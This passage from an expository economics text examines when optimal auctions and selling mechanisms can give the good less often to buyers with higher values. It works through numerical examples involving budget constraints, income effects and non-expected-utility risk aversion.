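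Brett and Weymark's single-crossing condition applies to offers with any number of attributes. James Mirrlees's better-known condition concerns indifference curves between one attribute and a payment, and does not extend to offers with more attributes. The usual way to obtain single-crossing utility curves for offers with several attributes is to assume that eagerness affects the buyer's trade-off between each attribute and money in the same direction, and that for any two offers, one has at least as much of every attribute. If we treat a lower payment on losing as an attribute, the offers to values 1 and 2 fail the second requirement, because one has the higher chance of winning and the other has the lower payment on losing.

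### Moore's downward constraints

Moore's *Global Incentive Constraints in Auction Design* (1983), the working paper version of an article published in the same issue of *Econometrica* as Maskin and Riley's, addresses this problem without the density condition. According to Maskin and Riley's summary, Moore makes somewhat stronger assumptions about preferences and includes every downward constraint in the seller's problem, so that no type gains by reporting any lower value, adjacent or not. The solution then satisfies all the upward constraints automatically.

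Moore derives many of the same properties of the optimal auction as Maskin and Riley, but not that the chance of winning rises with the buyer's value. The theorem therefore allows a non-monotone optimum without establishing that one occurs. It identifies the lies the seller must guard against when the chance of winning may fall as value rises. According to Yoon, Moore proved that the downward constraints are sufficient for one risk-averse buyer with finitely many possible values, and left the case of several buyers open. That case was difficult because a single good limits the combinations of winning chances the seller can offer. Yoon's answer for several buyers assumes linear utility.

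### Quality and warranties

In their 1987 study of a monopolist's product line, Moore and Matthews went further and fully characterised the optimal menus, including those in which quality or warranty cover falls as eagerness rises. García notes that they give a three-type example in which the optimal menu is non-monotone, and conditions that any such menu must satisfy.

Moore and Matthews use a method similar to Moore's. Brett and Weymark report that no two utility curves in the model cross more than twice, and that Moore and Matthews use this property to solve it without the upward constraints. They first show that every adjacent downward constraint binds, so each type is indifferent between its own offer and the one just below. They then show that the resulting menu also satisfies the upward constraints.

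The study also identifies preferences that restore monotonicity for each attribute separately. Quality increases with the buyer's type under constant absolute risk aversion, and warranty cover does so if risk tolerance, the reciprocal of absolute risk aversion, is concave.

The logarithmic menu fits this pattern if we treat the chance of winning as the chance that a product works, and the warranty as the part of the price that the seller refunds if it fails. Risk tolerance is then 1 + w, which is linear and therefore weakly concave. The refund rises from 0.43 for value 1 to 0.73 for value 2, while quality falls from 0.405 to 0.375. Since absolute risk aversion is not constant, the study's conditions do not require quality to rise with value.

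### Several attributes with linear utility

García shows that when the seller controls several attributes, the optimum can be non-monotone even without risk aversion. With quasi-linear utility, the seller maximises the total surplus from trade minus buyers' rents. An attribute can fall with type if supplying more of another attribute reduces what it adds to this difference. This may happen because the two are substitutes in the surplus, or because supplying both together leaves more rent to eager buyers. García finds such optima for an open set of parameter values, so small changes in the parameters do not eliminate them.

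For example, let the buyer's type t be uniform on [0,1]. The buyer values amounts y and z of two attributes at (1 + t)y + 3tz, and the seller's cost is y²/2 + z²/2 + yz/2. More eager types value both attributes more, but the last term in the cost makes it expensive to supply both. After subtracting the cost of rents, the seller maximises

2ty + (6t − 3)z − y²/2 − z²/2 − yz/2.

For types up to 0.6, the seller supplies only the first attribute, in the amount y = 2t. As t rises from 0.6 to 1, the seller increases the second attribute, z, from 0 to 2.67 and cuts y from 1.2 to 0.67. If the seller could supply only one attribute, its optimal amount would never fall as t rises.

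## What happens when buyers are short of money?

A buyer may value a business at 10 million but have only 2 million to spend, because lenders cannot tell whether the business is worth that much to the buyer. Che and Gale (2000), in *The Optimal Mechanism for Selling to a Budget-Constrained Buyer*, cite a US sale of radio licences as evidence that such limits affect real auctions. Feng, Hartline and Li (2019), in *Optimal Auctions vs. Anonymous Pricing*, write the utility of a buyer with value v and budget w as v x − p if the payment p is at most w, and as minus infinity otherwise. Each unit of money counts the same up to the budget, and the buyer cannot pay more than that. In this model, a buyer's value is the most they would pay if they had the money.

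### A budget the seller knows

When all buyers have the same budget w and the seller knows it, Myerson's monotonicity still holds. No offer can charge more than w, so every buyer can afford every offer, and the seller must ensure that no buyer gains by taking an offer meant for another value. These are the linear constraints in Myerson's proof, so the chance of winning cannot fall as value rises, and the payment identity holds. Since payments rise with value, the budget adds only the condition that the highest type's payment not exceed w.

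The budget condition only needs to hold for average payments. Pai and Vohra (2011) point out in *Optimal Auctions with Financially Constrained Bidders* that the seller can charge each buyer the average amount whether they win or lose, so a buyer whose average payment is within the budget never has to exceed it.

With one buyer, the best mechanism is still a single price. Che and Gale prove this assuming that v(1 − F(v)), the revenue from a price of v, is concave in v. With a menu of lotteries, the seller in effect charges a separate price for each slice of probability, and the average of these prices cannot exceed the budget. Because revenue is concave in price, the seller does best by charging the same price for every slice. That price is Myerson's optimal price if the buyer can afford it, and otherwise the buyer's whole budget. If the value is uniform on [0,1] and the budget is 0.3, the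 price falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

Laffont and Robert (1996) found in *Optimal auction with financially constrained buyers* that, with several buyers, the seller should hold an all-pay auction with a suitable minimum bid. Buyers with values above a cutoff all bid their entire budget, and the seller picks a winner among them at random. The seller cannot charge any of them more than the budget, so if it offered those with the highest values a better chance of winning, the others would take that offer too.

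For example, take two buyers, each with a value uniform on [0,2] and a budget of 1. Without the budget, the seller would set a reserve price of 1, and the highest type would pay 1.25 on average. With the budget, the optimal auction works as follows.

| Buyer's value | Chance of winning | Payment, win or lose |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.949 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.949 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| just below 1.549 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
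| 1.549 or more | 0.89 | 1 |

The auction earns 0.824, compared with 0.833 if buyers had unlimited funds. The chance of winning never falls as value rises, although a buyer with value 1.6 sometimes beats one with value 2. The pooling at the top resembles Myerson's ironing but has a different cause, since virtual values rise throughout this example.

The lowest value that can win has dropped from 1 to 0.949. By the payment identity, giving a low type a better chance reduces what every higher type pays, which is normally a pure loss to the seller. Here it also makes room under the budget, so the seller can separate more of the high types. Pai and Vohra show that the seller should therefore rank buyers by

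v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) + η/f(v),

where η is the revenue the seller would gain per buyer for each unit by which a small change raised the budget.

Pai and Vohra also correct the original result. This auction is optimal if the virtual value rises and the density of values never increases, but a rising virtual value alone is not enough. In their counterexample, two buyers have density 2v on [0,1] and a budget of 0.5. The seller can do better by also pooling a small interval of middle values. Within the interval, pooling moves chances of winning from higher values to lower ones. The lower values are rarer, so each one's chance rises by more than each higher one's falls. The payment identity therefore subtracts a larger total from the highest payment, which frees some of the budget. The corrected auction is still monotone.

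In other work on known budgets, Maskin (2000), in *Auctions, development, and privatization*, looks for the most efficient auction instead of the one that raises the most revenue. Malakhov and Vohra (2005), in *Optimal Auctions for Asymmetrically Budget Constrained Bidders*, study two bidders, only one of whom has a limited budget.

### A lottery ticket for the buyer who cannot pay

Monotonicity in value can fail when the seller does not know who is short of money. Suppose a single buyer has either a value of 10 and a budget of 2, or a value of 4 and a budget of 4. The seller offers either the good for 4 or a ticket for 2 that wins it with probability 1/2.

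| Buyer | Utility from the good for 4 | Utility from the ticket for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value 10, budget 2 | cannot afford it | 10 × 1/2 − 2 = 3 |
| Value 4, budget 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 × 1/2 − 2 = 0 |

The buyer with value 10 takes the ticket and wins the good half the time, while the buyer with value 4 buys the good and gets it for certain. The tie in the second row does not matter, because a price of 3.90 for the good would break it.

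No mechanism can earn more than this menu. A buyer with a budget of 2 never pays more than 2, and a buyer with a value of 4 never pays more than 4 on average. The menu collects these maximum amounts, so it is optimal whatever the probabilities of the two types. If the types are equally likely, it earns 3 on average, while a fixed price of either 2 or 4 earns only 2.

Every other optimal mechanism is also non-monotone. To match this revenue, the seller must collect an average of 4 from the buyer with value 4, who will agree only if they get the good for certain and is left with no surplus. The seller must also collect an average of 2 from the buyer with value 10, who can never pay more than 2 and so must pay exactly 2 in every outcome. The buyer with value 4 can also afford this offer and would gain by taking it unless 4x − 2 ≤ 0, where x is the offer's chance of winning. So the buyer with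 value 10 wins at most half the time.

If the seller used a monotone rule, revenue would fall to 2. The offer meant for a buyer with value 10 would cost at most 2 and win at least as often as the offer meant for a buyer with value 4, so a buyer with value 4 would never pay more than 2 either.

Only one of the two constraints in Myerson's proof applies here. The buyer with value 4 must not want the ticket, but the buyer with value 10 need not prefer the ticket to the good at a price of 4. They would much prefer the good, which would give them a utility of 6, but they can't afford it. Myerson's proof adds the two constraints together, so it doesn't work here.

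The ticket requires losers to pay. *Evaluating the Performance of Approximation Mechanisms under Budget Constraints* (Carbajal and Mu'alem, 2026) rules out such payments, citing an argument that lotteries with entry fees are rare because sellers can manipulate them. Without payments from losers, the best mechanism in this example is a plain price, set at 4 if buyers with value 4 are more common and at 2 if buyers with value 10 are. At a price of 4, the buyer with value 4 always gets the good and the buyer with value 10 never does, so even a plain price can produce an allocation that is not monotone in value.

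### What incentive compatibility still requires

Among buyers with the same budget, the chance of winning must still rise with value. Any two of them can afford each other's offers, so both of Myerson's constraints apply. Feng and colleagues prove this in a lemma about a single buyer with a private budget. For each budget, the mechanism acts as a price schedule on which each further unit of probability costs at least as much as the last. The buyer keeps buying probability until the next unit costs more than it is worth to them, their money runs out, or they are certain to win.

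Feng and colleagues stress that this condition is necessary but not sufficient. A seller who charged 2 to buyers with a budget of 2 and 4 to buyers with a budget of 4 would satisfy it for each budget separately, but the richer buyers would claim to have a budget of 2 and pay 2.

When each offer charges a fixed amount, win or lose, a buyer with a higher value can have a lower chance of winning only if they also have a smaller budget, as in the ticket example. Suppose instead that one buyer has a higher value than another and at least as large a budget. The first buyer can then afford the second's offer. If the second can also afford the first's, Myerson's argument applies to the pair, so the first wins at least as often. If not, the first is paying more than the second, and would do so only for a greater chance of winning.

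This argument can fail when payments are random. Pai and Vohra note that a seller could make buyers prove their wealth by charging them their whole reported budget with a tiny probability. Poorer buyers could not risk overstating their budgets, so the seller could give richer buyers better terms.

Carbajal and Mu'alem prove a related result for sales to one buyer, who pays nothing unless they get the item. If the buyer settles ties in the seller's favour, the average payment never falls when the buyer's value, budget or both rise. The ticket example is consistent with this result because the buyer with value 10, who pays less than the buyer with value 4, also has the smaller budget.

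### One buyer with a private budget

Che and Gale find the optimal mechanism for selling to a single risk-neutral buyer whose value and budget are both private and may be correlated. They assume that, for each budget, revenue is strictly concave in the price. The seller posts a price for each probability of winning, and each additional bit of probability costs at least as much as the last. A single take-it-or-leave-it price is optimal only when even the poorest buyer could afford the price the seller would set without budget limits.

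If value and budget are independent and uniform on [0,1], the optimal schedule charges

1 − 0.143 (18.49 − 10.49x)^(2/3)

for a chance x of getting the good. The price of probability starts at a rate of about 0.38 and rises to 0.50, and the good for certain costs about 0.43. Buyers then choose the following chances.

| Value | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.3 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
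| 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 or more | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1 |

Che and Gale describe value and budget as perfect complements in this mechanism, because one is useless without the other. A buyer with value 0.42 gains nothing from a budget above 0.2, and a buyer with a budget of 0.1 gains nothing from a value above 0.42. The chance of winning never falls along a row or down a column. But a buyer with value 0.9 and budget 0.1 gets the good 26 per cent of the time, and a buyer with value 0.45 and budget 0.5 gets it 72 per cent of the time. Non-monotonicity in value therefore does not depend on the two carefully chosen types in the ticket example.

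The schedule earns 0.193 on average, while a single price for the whole good earns at most 0.148. However, selling chances of getting the good at a flat rate of 0.42 earns almost as much as the schedule.

In this example, the chance of winning, averaged over budgets, rises with value. It rises in each column of the table, where the budget is fixed. Values and budgets are also independent, so buyers at every value have the same mix of budgets. The average can fall only if buyers with higher values tend to have smaller budgets.

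The possibility that a buyer is short of money can change the best mechanism even if everyone can afford everything on offer. In another of Che and Gale's examples, the buyer's value is 2 or 5 and their budget is either 4 or at least 5, with all four combinations equally likely. If every buyer could pay 5, the seller would charge 5 and never sell to a buyer with value 2. Since some cannot pay 5, the seller offers the good for 4 or a one-in-three chance of it for 2/3. This earns 2.33 on average, compared with 2 from the best single price. The seller could get the same result by asking 4 at first and cutting the price to 2 after a delay long enough to make the good worth a third as much to the buyer.

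Che and Gale also consider a seller who can demand a cash bond, which stops buyers from exaggerating their budgets but not from hiding money. The bond is useless if buyers with larger budgets tend to have higher values, in a precise statistical sense, because the seller would then like to charge rich buyers more, and they can always pretend to be poor. It can be very valuable if buyers with larger budgets tend to have lower values. Suppose v is uniform on [0,1] and a buyer with value v always has a budget of 2 − v. Every buyer can afford to pay their full value, but a seller without a bond would charge 1/2. With a bond, the seller can charge 2 minus the amount the buyer deposits, so each buyer deposits their whole budget and pays exactly v. Carbajal and Mu'alem show that, with this kind of relationship between budgets and values, a bond can multiply revenue by an arbitrarily large factor.

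A bond would not change the ticket example. The seller's problem there is that the richer buyer might take the poorer buyer's ticket, and a bond does not stop buyers from pretending to be poorer than they are.

### Several buyers with private budgets

Pai and Vohra extend the analysis to several identical buyers. They assume that value and budget are independent, that each budget on a finite list is equally likely, that virtual value rises with value, and that the density of values never rises. The optimal auction is again all-pay, but the highest bidder need not win outright, according to the published version, *Optimal auctions with financially constrained buyers* (2014).

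Suppose each buyer has a budget of either L or a larger amount, H. Poor buyers whose values are above a cutoff all bid L. In an ordinary all-pay auction, a rich buyer with a value just above that cutoff could beat all of them by bidding slightly more than L. The optimal auction treats bids slightly above L as equal to L and, if nobody bids higher, chooses the winner at random from this group. To escape the tie, a rich buyer would have to bid substantially more than L. This is worthwhile only for those with considerably higher values, so the other rich buyers above the cutoff also bid L.

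This tie arises because the adjusted virtual value drops at the cutoff. Selling more often to types just below the cutoff lowers the payments of higher types with either budget, which loosens both budget limits. Selling more often to rich buyers just above it loosens only the limit H. The seller therefore gains less from selling to the buyer with the slightly higher value. Rich buyers can take each other's offers, so their chance of winning cannot fall as their value rises, and the seller irons the drop as Myerson would.

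The resulting auction is monotone at each budget but not across budgets. A poor buyer with the highest possible value remains in the tie at L, and so wins less often than a rich buyer whose value is just high enough to avoid the tie.

Pai and Vohra prove that, in the optimal auction, the seller cannot gain by giving poor buyers money to help them compete. Rich buyers would claim the money too, so the seller would have to pay every buyer. Giving each buyer one unit relaxes every budget by one unit, but it raises revenue by at most one unit per buyer, which is no more than the gift costs. The random tie helps poor buyers at less cost to the seller, by letting them sometimes beat richer rivals with higher values.

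### How many offers does the seller need?

Che and Gale's schedule contains infinitely many offers, whereas Myerson's seller needs only one price for a single buyer. Carbajal and Mu'alem show that a short menu can keep the revenue loss small when losers pay nothing and every value and budget lies between two positive limits. If the upper limit is four times the lower one, a menu of at most 16 offers guarantees half the optimal revenue, and 64 offers guarantee 80 per cent. This holds however value and budget are correlated. The proof rounds values and budgets down to a grid and uses the result that payments rise with both.

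The guarantee disappears when there are no such limits. Suppose that for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the buyer has value 4ⁱ and budget 2ⁱ with probability 1/2ⁱ. For each i, the seller offers the good with probability 1 − 1/2ⁱ at a price of 2ⁱ, which the buyer pays only on winning. Each type chooses the offer that would use up its whole budget. Every i then adds at least 1/2 to expected revenue, so the total is infinite, whereas a menu with m offers earns at most 2m. Carbajal and Mu'alem find an example with the same property in which value and budget are independent, so the result does not require correlation between them. Infinite expected revenue is an artefact of the model, but in finite versions of such examples the best menu of any fixed length can still fall arbitrarily far short of the optimal revenue.

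Carbajal and Mu'alem also show how much revenue a seller can lose when monotonicity in value is imposed. Some computational work requires that no buyer prefer another type's offer, including offers they cannot afford, because this turns the seller's problem into a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly. Both of Myerson's constraints then apply to every pair of types, so the chance of winning must rise with value. Suppose the buyer has a value of 101 and a budget of 100 with probability 0.99, and otherwise a value of 102 and a budget of 1. A price of 100 earns 99 on average. Under the stricter requirement, the seller can earn no more than 1. The buyer with value 102 must win at least as often as the buyer with value 101 but can pay at most 1, so the buyer with value 101 would prefer that offer if charged more than 1.

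### Has monotonicity failed, or is value the wrong measure?

One can read these results as a failure of Myerson's monotonicity. Value determines how much benefit a sale creates, so a rule that gives the good to a buyer who values it at 4 and often denies it to one who values it at 10 is wasteful, and monotonicity would exclude it. A second, hidden dimension of type does not always explain the failure. In the ticket example, each value comes with only one budget, so a single number fully describes the buyer's private information, as in Myerson's model. Only the utility function differs, and a seller who relied on Myerson's theorem to rule out non-monotone mechanisms would earn less.

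The other reading is that value alone is the wrong measure of a buyer's strength. The buyer with value 10 wins less often because they cannot afford the offer with the better chance of winning, and monotonicity returns when we compare buyers who have the same amount of money. In the examples with capped utility or constant absolute risk aversion, by contrast, higher-value buyers could have taken the offer with the better chance but preferred not to.

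Credit has the same effect. Che and Gale consider a buyer who will earn more later and a seller who can lend. In the ticket example, the seller could charge 4 for the good and offer a loan of 2 with an interest charge of 6. The buyer with value 4 would pay cash. The buyer with value 10 would pay 2 now and 8 later, for a total equal to their full value. Both would get the good for certain, so the chance of winning would no longer fall with value, even though neither buyer's value has changed.

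This second reading explains the examples better, but it does not supply a replacement for value. The obvious candidate, the smaller of value and budget, is the most a buyer is willing and able to pay, but it does not always rank buyers by how often they win. It puts the two buyers in the ticket example in the right order, at 2 and 4, but fails in Che and Gale's uniform example. There, a buyer with value 0.42 and budget 0.5 gets the good 48 per cent of the time, while one with value 0.9 and budget 0.3 gets it 73 per cent of the time, even though the smaller number is 0.42 for the first buyer and 0.3 for the second.

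Che and Gale show that no formula based only on the distribution of the smaller of a buyer's value and budget can identify the best way to sell. If the value is uniform on [0,1] and the budget is 2, the seller should charge 1/2 and earns 1/4. If the value is 2 and the budget is uniform on [0,1], the smaller of the two has the same distribution, but the seller should sell chances of getting the good at a rate of 2 per unit of probability. Every buyer then spends their whole budget, and the seller earns 1/2. A shortage of money and a low value both limit what a buyer will pay for the good, but only a buyer who is short of money will spend everything they have on a small chance of getting it.

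## What changes with income effects or non-expected utility?

Even without a hard budget, a buyer may value each remaining dollar more as they spend. Baisa (2017), in *Auction design without quasilinear preferences*, studies this milder case, which includes hard budgets as a limit. He assumes that buyers are risk averse and that the good is normal, meaning that richer buyers are willing to pay more for it, all else equal.

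The second assumption, that buyers have an income effect, is new. In Maskin and Riley's leading case, the buyer would pay v for the good at any level of wealth. In Baisa's model, each payment makes buyers poorer and so less willing to pay for the rest of what is for sale.

### The first slice of probability is worth the most

In Baisa's example, a buyer has savings of 100, and their utility is the square root of their money, plus 4 if they have the good. The buyer values the good at 64, because √36 + 4 equals √100.

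Suppose the seller offers this buyer only a chance q of the good, for a fee due whether they win or lose. The buyer accepts if 4q + √(100 − fee) is at least 10, so the most they will pay is 80q − 16q². That is 64 for the good with certainty, but 36 for a one-half chance, or 72 per unit of probability. The rate approaches 80 as q approaches zero, because a smaller fee leaves the buyer with more money and each unit then matters less to them.

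A seller facing several such buyers can therefore earn more by dividing the chance of winning among them. If n identical buyers each get a 1/n chance, the seller can collect 80 − 16/n in total, which is 72 from two buyers, 76 from four and 78.40 from ten. In a first-price or second-price auction, no buyer would bid more than 64.

Risk aversion alone would not produce this gain. If the good is equivalent to a sum of money v, a risk-averse buyer never pays more than v per unit of probability on average, however small the chance of winning.

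### A richer buyer with a higher value and no chance of winning

Income effects can also make the most profitable rule non-monotone. Suppose there are ten buyers, each equally likely to be either of the following kinds. Both kinds have square-root utility for money.

| Savings | Utility from the good | Value | Highest rate paid for a small chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 64 | 80 |
| 2,500 | 0.7 | 69.51 | 70 |

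The richer buyer has the higher value mainly because money matters less to them. Spending 70 barely changes their marginal utility of money, so they will pay about the same price per unit of probability for a small chance of getting the good as for the good itself.

Suppose the seller holds a raffle with an entry fee of 15.35 and gives the good to a random entrant. If the poorer buyers enter and the richer ones stay out, each entrant wins with probability 0.1998. The fee is then about 76.80 per unit of probability, which is just low enough for the poorer buyers and too high for the richer ones. With five entrants on average, the seller earns 76.73.

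No monotone rule can earn that much. Such a rule must give richer buyers at least as good a chance as poorer ones, so richer buyers would receive the good in at least half of all sales. Since they pay at most 70 per unit of probability and poorer buyers at most 80, revenue could not exceed 75.

In this example, monotonicity holds among buyers with the same savings because their utility has Siedner's additive form. As with budgets, a higher-value buyer can win less often than a lower-value one only if the two differ in something besides how much they want the good. But here the higher-value buyer could afford to enter and chooses not to.

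### The probability demand mechanism

A raffle works well only if the seller knows what to charge. Baisa allows buyers' types to depend on a common state, such as strong or weak demand, that the seller cannot observe. A price that suits strong demand would leave tickets unsold when demand is weak. The seller also cannot learn the state through side-bets like Myerson's, because the buyers are risk averse.

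Baisa's alternative, the probability demand mechanism, treats the chance of winning as a divisible good with a total supply of 1:

1. Each buyer reports a type and a demand curve, which gives the probability they would buy at each price per unit of probability.
2. The seller finds the lowest price at which total demand equals 1. Each buyer's chance of winning is the amount they demand at that price.
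3. To find a buyer's average payment, the seller subtracts the other buyers' demand from 1 at every price. The result is a supply curve, and the buyer pays for each slice of probability the price at which that slice became available.
4. The seller splits the average payment between winning and losing in the way that the buyer, given their reported type, likes best.

With two buyers from Baisa's example, each demands a win probability of 100/p − p/64, up to a maximum of 1, at a price of p per unit of probability. Total demand is 1 at a price of 65.58, so each gets a half chance. The rival's demand starts to fall below 1 at a price of 54.16, so each buyer pays only that rate for the first slices of probability, and 29.82 in all. The seller earns 59.64, less than the 64 from a second-price auction. With three such buyers, competition raises the price of the early slices and the seller earns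 67.78.

These figures assume that buyers report their true demand, although they would gain by exaggerating it. In the two-buyer case, a buyer pays 29.82 for a half chance that would cost 32.79 at the final price. The saving makes them richer, and because the good is normal, they want a little more of it. Baisa proves that understating demand is never better than reporting at least the true amount. Honest demand curves therefore give a lower bound on revenue, even though he does not solve for the equilibrium.

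### How the revenue compares

If participation is voluntary, no mechanism can collect more per unit of probability than the highest rate any buyer would pay for a small chance of winning. Baisa shows that expected revenue from the probability demand mechanism approaches this ceiling as the number of buyers grows. With many buyers, several have types close to the highest, and at prices well below the ceiling the others' demand would leave no probability for any one of them to buy.

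Auctions that always give the good to the highest bidder stay below the ceiling by a margin that does not shrink as buyers are added. Baisa proves this for equilibria without ties in first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions, with or without reserve prices and entry fees, provided a buyer can leave at no cost by bidding zero.

In his numerical example, each buyer values the good at between 5 and 15, with all values equally likely, and borrows to pay for it. A loan of m carries an interest rate of m per cent, so large payments cost disproportionately more than small ones. The probability demand mechanism earns more than the first-price and second-price auctions with four or more buyers. As the number of buyers grows, its revenue approaches 15, while the auctions' revenue approaches about 13.2, the most that any buyer would pay for the whole good.

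Selling to the highest bidder can also miss opportunities for mutual gain. Suppose two of the buyers with savings of 100 enter a second-price auction. Both bid 64, and each ends up with a utility of 10, the same as if they had not taken part. If each instead paid 32 for a 50% chance of winning, the seller would still receive 64 and each buyer's expected utility would rise to about 10.25. Baisa shows that when buyers know one another's types, the probability demand mechanism captures all such gains, as long as nobody plays a dominated strategy and the reported demand curves have no flat stretches. *Pareto efficient combinatorial auctions* (2020) finds that in some sales of several goods, income effects even make it possible to achieve efficiency while keeping honest reporting optimal for each buyer, whatever the others do.

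Baisa does not find the revenue-maximising mechanism. A buyer's type can include wealth, taste, borrowing costs and attitude to risk, and he considers an approach like Myerson's intractable with so many dimensions.

### Risk aversion that does not depend on the stakes

Baisa's buyers still maximise expected utility, which weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. Other theories of choice let the weights differ from the probabilities. In *Optimal Auctions: Non-Expected Utility and Constant Risk Aversion*, Gershkov, Moldovanu, Strack and colleagues (2022) find the best auction for a large class of such preferences.

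The class consists of preferences with constant risk aversion, a term from Safra and Segal's *Constant Risk Aversion, The Dual Theory, and the Gini Inequality Index*. A buyer's choice between two lotteries must not change when the same amount is added to every outcome, or when every outcome is multiplied by the same positive number. Constant absolute risk aversion requires only the first condition. A buyer who maximises expected utility and meets both conditions is risk neutral, so only buyers who do not maximise expected utility can meet both and be strictly risk averse.

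Menahem Yaari's dual utility is the simplest example. It is linear in money but distorts probabilities. Let g(x) be the sure sum that the buyer considers as good as a chance x of receiving 1. A risk-neutral buyer has g(x) = x, while a risk-averse one has g(x) < x whenever 0 < x < 1. An even chance of 1 or 2 is worth 1 + g(1/2), since the first unit is certain and only the second is at risk.

The table compares a buyer for whom g(x) = x² with one who has constant absolute risk aversion of degree 1. Each faces an even chance of a prize or nothing.

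| Prize | Sure equivalent, constant absolute risk aversion | Sure equivalent, g(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 2.5 |

A buyer with constant absolute risk aversion is almost risk neutral about the smallest prize, while the other buyer takes half off the average at every scale. Economists call the second buyer's behaviour first-order risk aversion, because the amount a buyer would pay to avoid a small risk shrinks only in proportion to the risk. Under expected utility with a smooth utility function, that amount shrinks with the square of the risk. Gershkov and colleagues argue that first-order risk aversion fits behaviour at modest stakes better, citing households that insure moderate losses at prices well above the average claim.

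The function x² arises in Yaari's theory, but it also describes a buyer who compares each outcome with every other outcome that might have occurred and counts shortfalls twice as heavily as gains. Theories that value complicated lotteries differently can still value a lottery with a single prize in the same way, and Gershkov and colleagues show that the optimal auction depends only on g.

### Full insurance

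In a full-insurance mechanism, an honest buyer with value v has the same surplus, V, in every outcome, so they pay v − V when they win and receive V when they lose.

Maskin and Riley found that a full-insurance mechanism makes too little use of risk as a deterrent. By contrast, Gershkov and colleagues prove that, with constant risk aversion, the seller can turn any incentive-compatible mechanism into a full-insurance one with the same allocation rule and the same utility for every type, without losing revenue. This is possible because a risk-averse buyer gives up some money on average in exchange for certainty, which a risk-neutral seller can provide at no cost.

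Insurance must not make lying more attractive. A buyer with value v who reports a lower value z gets what an honest buyer with value z would get, plus v − z if they win. In the original mechanism, both amounts may be uncertain, and their risks may partly offset each other. Full insurance makes the first amount certain, which removes this offset, so lying is no more attractive than before.

The result differs because the two theories value small lies differently. A buyer whose value is z + d, but who reports z, gets a sure sum plus a chance x of gaining d. Under smooth expected utility, a small gamble is worth nearly its average, x d, so the risk deters nobody from lying. Under constant risk aversion, it is worth only g(x) d, however small d is. If g(x) = x² and the chance of winning is one half, the liar values the gamble at d/4, half its average of d/2. The seller can therefore insure honest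 buyers completely and still expose liars to a risk they dislike.

### A range of rents, and a rule that falls

A buyer who overstates their value faces a possible loss instead of a possible gain. Reporting d too much brings a chance x of losing d, which the buyer treats as a sure loss of d(1 − g(1 − x)). In a full-insurance mechanism, honest utility can therefore grow at any rate V′(v) in the range

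g(x(v)) ≤ V′(v) ≤ 1 − g(1 − x(v)).

For a risk-neutral buyer, both limits equal x(v), which gives Myerson's payment identity. With g(x) = x² and x = 1/2, the growth rate can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4. Gershkov and colleagues prove that when x never falls with value, any growth rate within the limits makes the mechanism incentive compatible, so the seller can implement every monotone allocation rule.

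They add that the converse need not hold, because an incentive-compatible rule may not be monotone. Two types are enough to show this. Let g(x) = x², and let the buyer's value be 1 or 2.

- A buyer who reports 1 wins with probability 0.6, pays 1 on winning and pays nothing on losing.
- A buyer who reports 2 wins with probability 0.25, pays 1.60 on winning and receives 0.40 on losing.

A buyer with value 1 who reports truthfully gets a sure surplus of 0, and a buyer with value 2 who does so gets a sure surplus of 0.40. If the buyer with value 2 reported 1, they would have a 0.6 chance of gaining 1, which is worth 0.36 to them. If the buyer with value 1 reported 2, they would gain 0.40 on losing and lose 0.60 on winning, a gamble worth 0.40 − 0.4375, or about −0.04. Both buyers therefore strictly prefer to report truthfully, although the buyer with value 2 wins less than half as often. As with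 capped utility, however, the seller would do better by charging a fixed price of 1, which both types would pay, because the two offers bring in only 0.60 and 0.10 on average.

### The best menu for one buyer

From a buyer with value v, the seller collects v − V on winning and pays out V on losing, which averages v x − V. To keep V small, the seller lets it grow at the lowest permitted rate, g(x), starting from zero. Averaging over all types as Myerson did, expected revenue is

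∫ [v x(v) − ((1 − F(v))/f(v)) g(x(v))] f(v) dv.

The only change from Myerson's formula is that g(x) replaces x in the rent term, which makes the revenue from each type nonlinear in x. When g is convex, a small probability of winning creates very little rent, so the seller can earn more by giving a type a winning probability strictly between 0 and 1.

If the value is uniform on [0,1] and g(x) = x², the seller maximises v x − (1 − v)x² for each type. The slope is v − 2(1 − v)x, so the best chance is

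x(v) = v/(2(1 − v)) for v up to 2/3, and 1 above that.

This rises with v, so the seller can implement it. The payments follow from V.

| Buyer's value | Chance of winning | Payment on winning | Received on losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.199 | 0.001 |
| 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.389 | 0.011 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.472 | 0.028 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.067 |
| 2/3 or more | 1 | 0.549 | – |

The menu earns about 0.275 on average, compared with 0.25 from Myerson's price of 1/2. This buyer would respond to Myerson's price exactly as a risk-neutral buyer would. The menu excludes no buyer with a positive value, and buyers with the highest values pay 0.549 instead of 0.50.

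To see why buyers report truthfully under this menu, take a buyer with value 0.60 who considers reporting 0.50. That report would give them 0.028 for certain and an even chance of another 0.10. A risk-neutral buyer would value this at 0.078, which is more than the 0.067 from reporting truthfully. The buyer here values it at only 0.053, and so reports truthfully.

With a single buyer, a rule under which the chance of winning falls with value can never earn more than the best monotone rule, whatever the distribution. In any incentive-compatible full-insurance mechanism, nobody gains by understating their value, so a straight line that starts on the graph of V at v, with slope g(x(v)), never rises above the graph to the right. Replacing V with the highest convex curve that nowhere exceeds it leaves buyers with no more than before. The slope of the new curve at v is at least g(x(v)), so the seller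 can also sell at least as often to every type. The new chance of winning never falls with value, because the slope of a convex curve never falls. Under logarithmic utility, by contrast, a dip in the chance of winning could raise revenue, because insuring a buyer changed how much the next type up would gain from each win.

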